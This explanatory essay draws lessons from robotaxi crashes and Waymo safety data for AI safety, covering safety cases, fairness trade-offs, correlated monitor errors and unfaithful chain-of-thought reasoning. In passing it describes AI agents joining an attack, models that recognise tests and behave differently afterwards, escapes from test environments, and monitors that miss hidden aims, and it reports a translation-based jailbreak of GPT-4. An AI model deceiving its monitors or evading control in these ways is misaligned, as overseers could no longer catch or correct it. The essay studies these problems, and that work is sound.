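They overstate their case on Tempe when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture the official cause. The NTSB named the driver's inattention. Technical faults also mattered more than they suggest, because better tracking or working emergency braking would probably have saved the woman's life. But people at Uber decided to test software with known gaps at 45 mph, disable the backup and leave one person in charge of everything. Better management would have been more likely than a better algorithm to prevent later crashes as well.

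Dobbe has since applied the same approach to advanced AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report using system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of whole systems, including the people who run them. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents supports his view, because supervising thousands of fast-moving agents is an even harder version of Uber's monitoring problem.

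### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible. It was dangerous here because the software had not detected that a person was under the car. A safety routine only helps in the situations its designers anticipated, and emergencies are likely to involve situations they didn't.

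The dispute that followed was mostly about what Cruise had told the authorities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had at first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a bad internet connection had probably made it hard to see. It also found that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis soon afterwards.

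The omission was arguably worse for public safety than the original fault. Engineers could correct the pull-over routine once they knew about it, but regulators who don't know that a car dragged someone have no reason to take the other cars off the road.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published by far the most evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and draws its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, according to a summary on Human Progress. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* also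 reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

That was Waymo's own research, so a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is a useful check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

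The comparison required some judgement because human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and estimated that only 22% would have reached the police if a person had been driving. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. Misclassification seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 Waymo crashes.

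The results are less clear for individual cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable to the police.

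Insurance data make it less likely that Waymo looks safer than human drivers only because many people drive old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance.

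This evidence does not show that driverless cars in general are safe. Only Waymo volunteered the mileage that the IIHS needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but without mileage it can compare only the kinds of crash, not how often they happen. Waymo's results also apply only to the cities and conditions in which it operates. They are much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, which are too rare to measure reliably even over tens of millions of miles.

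### Methods that carry over

Some risk management procedures carry over to stronger models more easily than training methods, which may not work on them. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, requires one for autonomous vehicles but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of road tests. The developer has to state its safety claims, explain why they are true, provide evidence and keep checking them once the car is in use.

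Uber would have had difficulty writing a safety case, because one of its claims would have been that the driver would take over in an emergency, and the company's own camera footage was evidence against that.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI. A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, with its eight claims about misaligned models, has a similar structure. The format transfers well from cars to AI, but the evidence for AI is much weaker. A car company can cite millions of miles of driving, while an AI developer often has to infer what a model would do in situations nobody has tested.

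A safety case can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer therefore has to be able to reject a safety case. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB similarly recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate safety assessments from companies testing automated cars. Submitting one was voluntary at the time.

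Incident reporting is also relevant to other AI systems. Federal crash reports made the IIHS study possible, and California now requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents. But ConsumerAffairs notes that car companies generally don't have to disclose how far their vehicles drive, so regulators can't calculate crash rates. Incident reports for AI agents would similarly need to include the total number of runs, because five escapes from a test environment would be alarming in a hundred runs and much less so in a hundred million. Cruise's false report shows that a reporting system also needs some way to check what companies submit.

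Staged deployment means letting a system do more only after it has done well under tighter limits. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. AI developers do something similar when they give dangerous capabilities to a few vetted customers first. Staged deployment works for cars because a driving system that handles quiet streets badly will usually reveal its faults when tested there. But an AI model that recognises tests might behave well during the early stages and differently later. The Hugging Face attack also showed that the first stage has to begin inside the laboratory.

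### Why nobody can test for extinction by counting

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

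*n* = ln(20) / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. The more ambitious goal of measuring the death rate to within 20% would take nearly 9 billion miles.

The required mileage depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, so even the world's largest record of this kind was short of both figures. Waymo also keeps changing its software, and it isn't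 obvious how far results from an old version apply to a new one.

Still, the method can work for cars. If someone dies during the trial, investigators can find out why and engineers can fix the fault before the cars go back on the road. The method can't work for extinction, because a single failure would leave no one alive to learn from it.

Counting each year in which AI doesn't wipe out humanity as a successful trial gives only weak evidence of safety. Ten such years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%, and that assumes the risk stays the same while the systems become more powerful. The record is also biased, because people can check it only if they have survived. Developers therefore have to rely on smaller failures, tests of individual parts and arguments about how a disaster could happen.

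Critch has used another calculation to show how reliable AI would need to be if a great many operations could each go disastrously wrong. Suppose there are a million of them, and their failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. For a 55% chance that all of them go safely, each must have a probability *p* of being safe such that:

*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994, or 99.99994%

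That allows about six failures in ten million. At one failure in a million, an excellent rate for most products, the chance that everything goes safely falls to 37%.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. At Critch's level of reliability, a million independent operations produce 0.6 failures on average, usually none or one. If all the operations instead run on the same software and succeed or fail together, the average is still 0.6, but all million fail about once in 1.7 million times and otherwise none do. The independent operations are far more dangerous if one failure is enough to cause extinction, while the shared software is more dangerous if humanity could survive a few failures but not a million at once.

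Real systems fall somewhere in between. A thousand successful runs of the same model under the same conditions are little evidence of how it will behave under a condition that none of them met. Failures can also spread, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined one attack, and a criminal who finds a flaw can exploit it repeatedly. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out safeguards that might catch a failure before it does serious harm. It is best read as a warning that a system can be right almost every time and still be far from safe enough.

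### Harms that no single safe car prevents

Real fleets have already shared software faults. The NTSB noted that Uber's other Volvo test cars used the same system as the one that crashed, so none of them accounted for jaywalkers. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after its own crash. A correction can also reach every car almost as quickly as a mistake did, if the company finds and admits the fault. Similar flaws across models from different companies would be harder to correct, because no one company could fix them all.

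A fleet can also cause trouble when each car is operating cautiously. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. There were so many requests at once that responses were delayed. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it at once and block an ambulance.

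Autonomous vehicles can also cause harm without any fault. Suppose it costs less to keep an empty robotaxi circling than to park it. The streets would fill with empty cars that slow everyone down, including people who never use them, even if each car drove perfectly and each company made a reasonable decision. Those delays are a negative externality, and testing each car more thoroughly would not reduce them.

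Amodei and colleagues recognised the connection. They described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really care about, and suggested that systems might learn to take other people's interests into account. Raji and Dobbe replied that the parties have very unequal power. Those who build and control a system can choose its priorities even when they know that others will suffer for it. In the circling-taxi case, the companies would already know about the traffic but would need a reason to reduce it, such as a charge for driving empty or a limit on the number of cars. Only a public authority could impose such a measure on all of them.

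## Fairness, and whose interests AI serves

Engineers can measure the delays that empty robotaxis cause, but deciding whether those delays are acceptable requires weighing the owners' interests against those of other road users. Fairness researchers study questions like this, mostly for systems that assess people, such as defendants, borrowers and job applicants.

Critch and Krueger thought that work on fairness could eventually matter for human survival. The best evidence for a connection concerns mistakes that many AI systems share. Fairness is also relevant to whose values AI should follow and why developers race each other, but those arguments depend more on what powerful people choose to do.

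### Why fairness measures conflict

Group fairness means that a system treats groups, such as races or sexes, equally by some statistical measure. A system can satisfy one such measure while failing another.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same proportion of Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

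Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to show why:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
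- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

The equation comes from counting correct and wrong flags. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the fraction of the group wrongly flagged by the fraction who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

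Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 140 |
| All people rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. The designers could bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5% and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders and only 30% of group B's.

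Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which the base rate of recidivism was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The conflict extends beyond COMPAS. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three conditions for risk scores. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. The paper proves that all three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or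 nearly equal rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

More capable AI would reduce the harm but not remove the conflict. If the tool's PPV rose to 0.9 and its FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rate would drop to 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B. Far fewer people would be rated wrongly, but group A's rate would still be four times group B's.

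Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum sentence and the rest get the minimum. With a maximum of three years and a minimum of one, non-reoffenders in group A would serve over five months longer on average than those in group B. But if a high-risk rating instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive could benefit the defendant.

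The base rates themselves may also be unfair. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's base rate. Choosing a different fairness measure does not correct this.

### Whose values an AI system should follow

Alignment researchers face a similar choice when the people an AI system serves disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that AI ethics and AI safety overlap most directly on this subject. Among the 59 papers they judged to combine the two fields' concerns seriously, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with learning human preferences, compared with about 10% each among papers that ignored the other field. Many of the 59 apply a safety technique to an ethical question. In some papers hostile to the other field,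 researchers criticize that step because they doubt anyone can combine disputed values into a single target.

The usual way to train a chatbot on human preferences begins with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The process has to combine the raters' opinions, even if nobody has decided how. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that favours options which do well on average against all the others.

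Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, explains why no voting rule is obviously right. Suppose three equally large groups of users disagree about whether a chatbot asked about assisted dying should refuse to answer, give neutral information or offer personal advice.

- The first group prefers refusal, then information, then advice.
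- The second prefers information, then advice, then refusal.
- The third prefers advice, then refusal, then information.

Two of the three groups prefer refusal to information, two prefer information to advice, and two prefer advice to refusal, so whatever the chatbot does, a majority would prefer something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can at once handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to a third, and avoid letting one person's preferences always decide the result.

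Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by not forcing everyone to accept the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model could present the full range of reasonable views, let each user steer it towards a particular outlook, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would. Steering works well for a user's preferred tone or religious customs, but badly when one user's choice affects other people, as with a request for help in deceiving someone.

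Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. The model was less biased across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and about as capable. That is encouraging, but Anthropic still chose whom to ask and how to use the votes in training, and most people who use such models live outside the United States.

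In the comments under Critch's post on research areas, Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether AI itself should combine people's preferences. Kosoy thought the surest way to a good future for everyone was a system that takes input from the whole population. She added that building one would require better theory about combining preferences, and that a powerful system could amplify any faults in the method. Christiano expected firms and governments to use AI to represent their shareholders and citizens, much as they use other tools. He thought replacing the state with a procedure run by AI would probably be undesirable. His approach avoids having to design a new political system in software, but it preserves existing unfairness in who owns firms and whom governments listen to.

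Extinction is a special case because, as Critch and Krueger noted, nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Developers can therefore work on preventing it without first settling whose values should prevail. But people still disagree about how much risk developers should accept. For example, a dying patient might accept a higher risk from faster AI research than a healthy parent would, and one group might accept some risk to everyone in order to advance its political aims.

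### How toxicity filters can suppress a dialect

Efforts to make language models less offensive have repeatedly made them worse for minorities. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. The classifiers had learned from human raters who misread the dialect.

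The problem spread from classifiers to the models that developers trained with them. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist, which removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, but only 6% of those in English associated with white writers. The same year, Albert Xu and colleagues tested several methods for making a finished model less toxic and found that these methods made the model worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

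Newer training methods have not solved the problem. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but did not reduce this prejudice. In 2025 Joel Mire and colleagues found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American English. The reward models also tended to score answers in standard English higher, even when the user had written in African American English.

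This conflict is largely avoidable, unlike the one between fairness measures. Sap's team found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so better instructions and raters who know the dialect should help.

Neglecting a language can also be dangerous to people who don't speak it. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79% of them. Almost none of the requests worked in English. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since, but a safeguard that works mainly in English is unfair to speakers of other languages and easy for malicious users to get around with translation software.

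### When many decisions depend on similar models

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about a six-in-a-million chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same software and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is 30%, even though each employer is as accurate as before. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

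The example exaggerates the change, because human recruiters also share prejudices, though not completely. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. A Black applicant could therefore do better at other companies, but not if every company screened applicants as the worst ones do.

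Monoculture can also be bad for employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that each firm may do better by switching to the same more accurate algorithm, even though all of them do worse if they all switch. A second firm that ranks candidates separately may spot someone the first overlooked, but if the two share a ranking, the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left and has no independent check on the ranking's mistakes.

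Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when their companies and designs differed. So the models that employers would most want to buy may be the ones whose errors are least independent.

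*Monocultural Biases* (2026) links this research to group fairness, reporting that biases shared across language models cause applicants from some groups to be rejected by every employer more often than applicants from other groups. An earlier study by Connor Toups and colleagues of commercial text, image and speech systems found that some people got the wrong result from every system on the market, and that improvements to individual systems rarely helped them.

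However, monoculture doesn't necessarily make applicants worse off on average. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that employers will hire about as many people whether or not they use the same model. Applicants whom the shared model rates highly will get more offers and can choose the job they like best. This benefits applicants on average, but it doesn't help those whom every employer rejects.

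The same research matters for existential safety because developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, and the developer adds a second, equally good monitor. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of dangerous actions. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, both will miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models used as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

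This evidence comes from test questions and job applications, and it may not apply to models that watch for sabotage. But it undermines the assumption that several good monitors are much safer than one. Developers can measure the overlap directly by giving all their monitors the same examples of bad behaviour and counting the examples that all of them miss.

### Sharing control to remove the motive to race

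Critch has a more political reason for thinking that fairness makes extinction less likely. He argues that people fight less when things are fairer, so powerful AI systems should be "legibly fair", meaning that outsiders can see they are fair and have less reason to fight over them or build rivals. This is plausible, but he offers it as a judgement rather than the result of a study.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger apply the idea to races between developers. Two teams that each hope to gain wealth or power by building advanced AI first may both neglect safety, even if both understand the danger. The pressure to race would ease if several companies or governments could control one system together, for example by giving it instructions that reflect all their beliefs and values. A government with a secure share of the first powerful system would have less reason to rush to build its own.

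In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a team developing AI values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. Sharing the benefits and control fairly lowers *e*, because the losing team still gets much of what it wanted.

Suppose two evenly matched teams can each either be careful, which removes the danger, or cut corners. A team that cuts corners always beats a careful rival, but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster when it wins. The table gives one team's average payoff.

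| What the teams do | Bitter rivals (*e* = 1) | Shared control (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| This team cuts corners, the rival is careful | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| This team is careful, the rival cuts corners | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both cut corners | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Bitter rivals each do better by cutting corners on safety, whatever the other team does, so both cut corners and end up worse off than if both had been careful. With shared control, a team that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. But a team that expects its rival to cut corners still does best by cutting corners, because being careful would let the rival win without reducing the danger. Sharing control therefore removes the incentive to cheat a careful rival, but each team still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

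The plan also requires the leading team to give something up. Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a group that had gained much more power than everyone else would use techniques for sharing it. Critch and Krueger suggest that a trusted mediator might get the teams to agree on who would probably win, and then give the likely winner slightly more influence over a joint project. That might persuade the leader to join, but it rewards each team for its strength. People who could never have entered the race would have nothing to bargain with, so an arrangement that is fair to the teams could still be unfair to almost everyone else.

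Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that companies sharing control of a valuable technology may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from colluding against the public. They add that the companies' members may fall into groupthink, or may each assume that someone else is dealing with a danger that worries them all.

Deciding who can switch the system off is particularly hard. If all ten members of a committee must agree, one reckless member can keep a dangerous system running. If any member can switch it off alone, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 40%. That might be acceptable for a research project but not for a system that runs hospitals or power grids. A malicious member could also use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail.

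### Fair policies that kill and unfair ones that don't

A policy can also be fair and still threaten everyone's survival. Suppose a government approves an AI system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone but would benefit everyone equally if it worked. This decision would satisfy group fairness measures, because they compare how a policy treats different groups and don't limit the total harm.

Critch, who rated fairness research six out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, has a broader notion of fairness. He thinks it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving all of humanity a say. By that standard, the government's policy is unfair if the government consulted nobody. But even if a referendum approved the same policy, children would have had no vote, and the system would be no less likely to kill everyone.

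A biased hiring tool can cause serious injustice without threatening human survival. Employers have good reason to fix it, and developers may be able to help by changing the internal workings of the tool's model.

Some injustices are harder to classify. Kosoy distinguished a future in which AI serves nobody, and everything people value is lost, from one in which it serves a small minority who gain absolute power over everyone else. She thought the second was arguably better, though not in every imaginable version. Critch and Krueger leave the second kind of future out of ARCHES because humanity would survive it. Permanent rule by a minority would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

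## Transparency, for those affected and for those who oversee

An employer can fix a biased hiring tool only after somebody notices the bias. A rejected applicant is unlikely to notice it, because she sees only her own result and can't tell whether the same résumé under another name would have earned an interview. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both call for more transparency, but they often want different information disclosed, and to different people.

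The interests of people affected by AI decisions and people who oversee AI systems overlap most clearly in experiments on whether models state the real reasons for their decisions. Models often leave out a reason that influenced the decision, which is bad both for an applicant subject to that decision and for anyone who hopes to catch a dangerous system by reading its reasoning.

### Three kinds of transparency

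People affected by a decision need an explanation of it. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, which lets them correct errors in their records or complain about discrimination. AI ethics researchers have pushed hardest for such explanations, because people harmed by an automated decision often have no other way to challenge it. The explanation has to be true and simple enough to act on, but it doesn't have to describe how the software works.

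People who oversee a model, such as its developer's engineers or government testers, need to understand how it works internally. AI safety researchers ask for this most, because they worry about models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Someone refused a loan would learn nothing from a model's billions of internal numbers, but a researcher with the right tools might find a warning sign in them.

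Regulators, outside researchers and the public need companies to disclose what they have built, how they built it and what went wrong in testing. Both communities want this. Ethics researchers use the information to trace harms to their source. Dodge and his colleagues, for instance, needed access to the text of C4 to show that a blocklist had stripped minority dialects from it. Safety researchers want to know about dangerous abilities, preferably before a release. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now publish similar but much longer documents that also cover hacking and biological weapons.

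Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list transparency among the main concerns the two fields share, but add that each field works largely without the other when it studies how machines reason.

### Reasons that models leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like an easy route to transparency because anyone can read it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning faithful only if it includes every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it, though it need not record every computation.

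In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this with questions about two people in an ambiguous situation. They included weak evidence pointing to one person, then swapped it so that it pointed to the other. A model that relied on the evidence would change its answer, but the models often chose whoever fitted a social stereotype both times. They gave the evidence weight when it supported that choice and little when it didn't, and their written reasoning did not mention the stereotype.

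Turpin's team also gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions and never mentioned the pattern. When the team's cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

Those models are long out of date. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer ones on a task that companies already give to AI. Each model read real résumés from the IT industry and decided whether to interview the candidates. Karvonen and Marks changed only the details that signalled race or sex, such as the name, so any consistent difference in the decisions had to come from those details. They also told the models not to discriminate,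 using four wordings of the instruction.

In a simple version of the test, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Mistral Small, for example, went from a 2-point gap in favour of Black candidates to an 11-point gap.

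The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For race, this is the reverse of what Kline and his colleagues found among large US employers, but it is still discrimination. Karvonen and Marks suspected that praise for diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the bias, but when they deleted every such phrase, it stayed about the same size.

They then checked the written reasoning for signs of the bias, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had a gap of 10 to 11 points in one setting. Changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had changed the model's decision on 63 résumés, and they found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning for any of them.

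Sometimes, though, the reasoning did affect the answers. When three commercial models answered only yes or no, details about Meta produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. Making the models reason in writing first removed the gap, but it came back when the instructions also required the top 10%.

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for, whereas Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had one model suggest factors that might affect a decision, create pairs of applications that differed in each factor, and check whether the tested model cited the factor when its decision changed. They tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions.

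In one example, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one case and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. A rejected applicant who asked why would have heard about her debts and had no reason to suspect that religion was involved.

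Many of these effects are small, and the models' answers did mention many other factors that influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. They found, for example, that the model QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish, a preference some employers might want. But an employer can't judge whether a preference is legitimate without knowing it exists.

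Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers. An auditor who checked only the reasoning could therefore clear a model that discriminates.

### Removing a bias from the inside

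Karvonen and Marks had more success with the models' internal workings. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks ran made-up scenarios through the models and compared the average activations for, say, Black and white people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint of that direction. For a single direction, the edit is:

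*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is how far the activation lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. Suppose the groups average 2 and 6, so *b* is 4. The edit moves résumés at 2.5 and 5.5 to 4 and leaves the rest of their activations unchanged. The later stages of the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two résumés.

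The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. It worked even when the résumés had no names and the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group, such as one for Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

Morehouse is a historically Black college, and the models had evidently inferred race from it. Deleting only the names from résumés is therefore an unreliable remedy.

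The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and the prompts generally lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on models whose developers had published the weights. An employer that rents a closed model would need the developer to make the edit.

### From hidden bias to dangerous intentions

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another's reasoning for signs of sabotage or deception. This monitor has much the same limitation as a compliance officer who reads a hiring model's explanations. If race can change a hiring decision without appearing in the model's reasoning, a harmful aim might also change a model's actions without appearing there.

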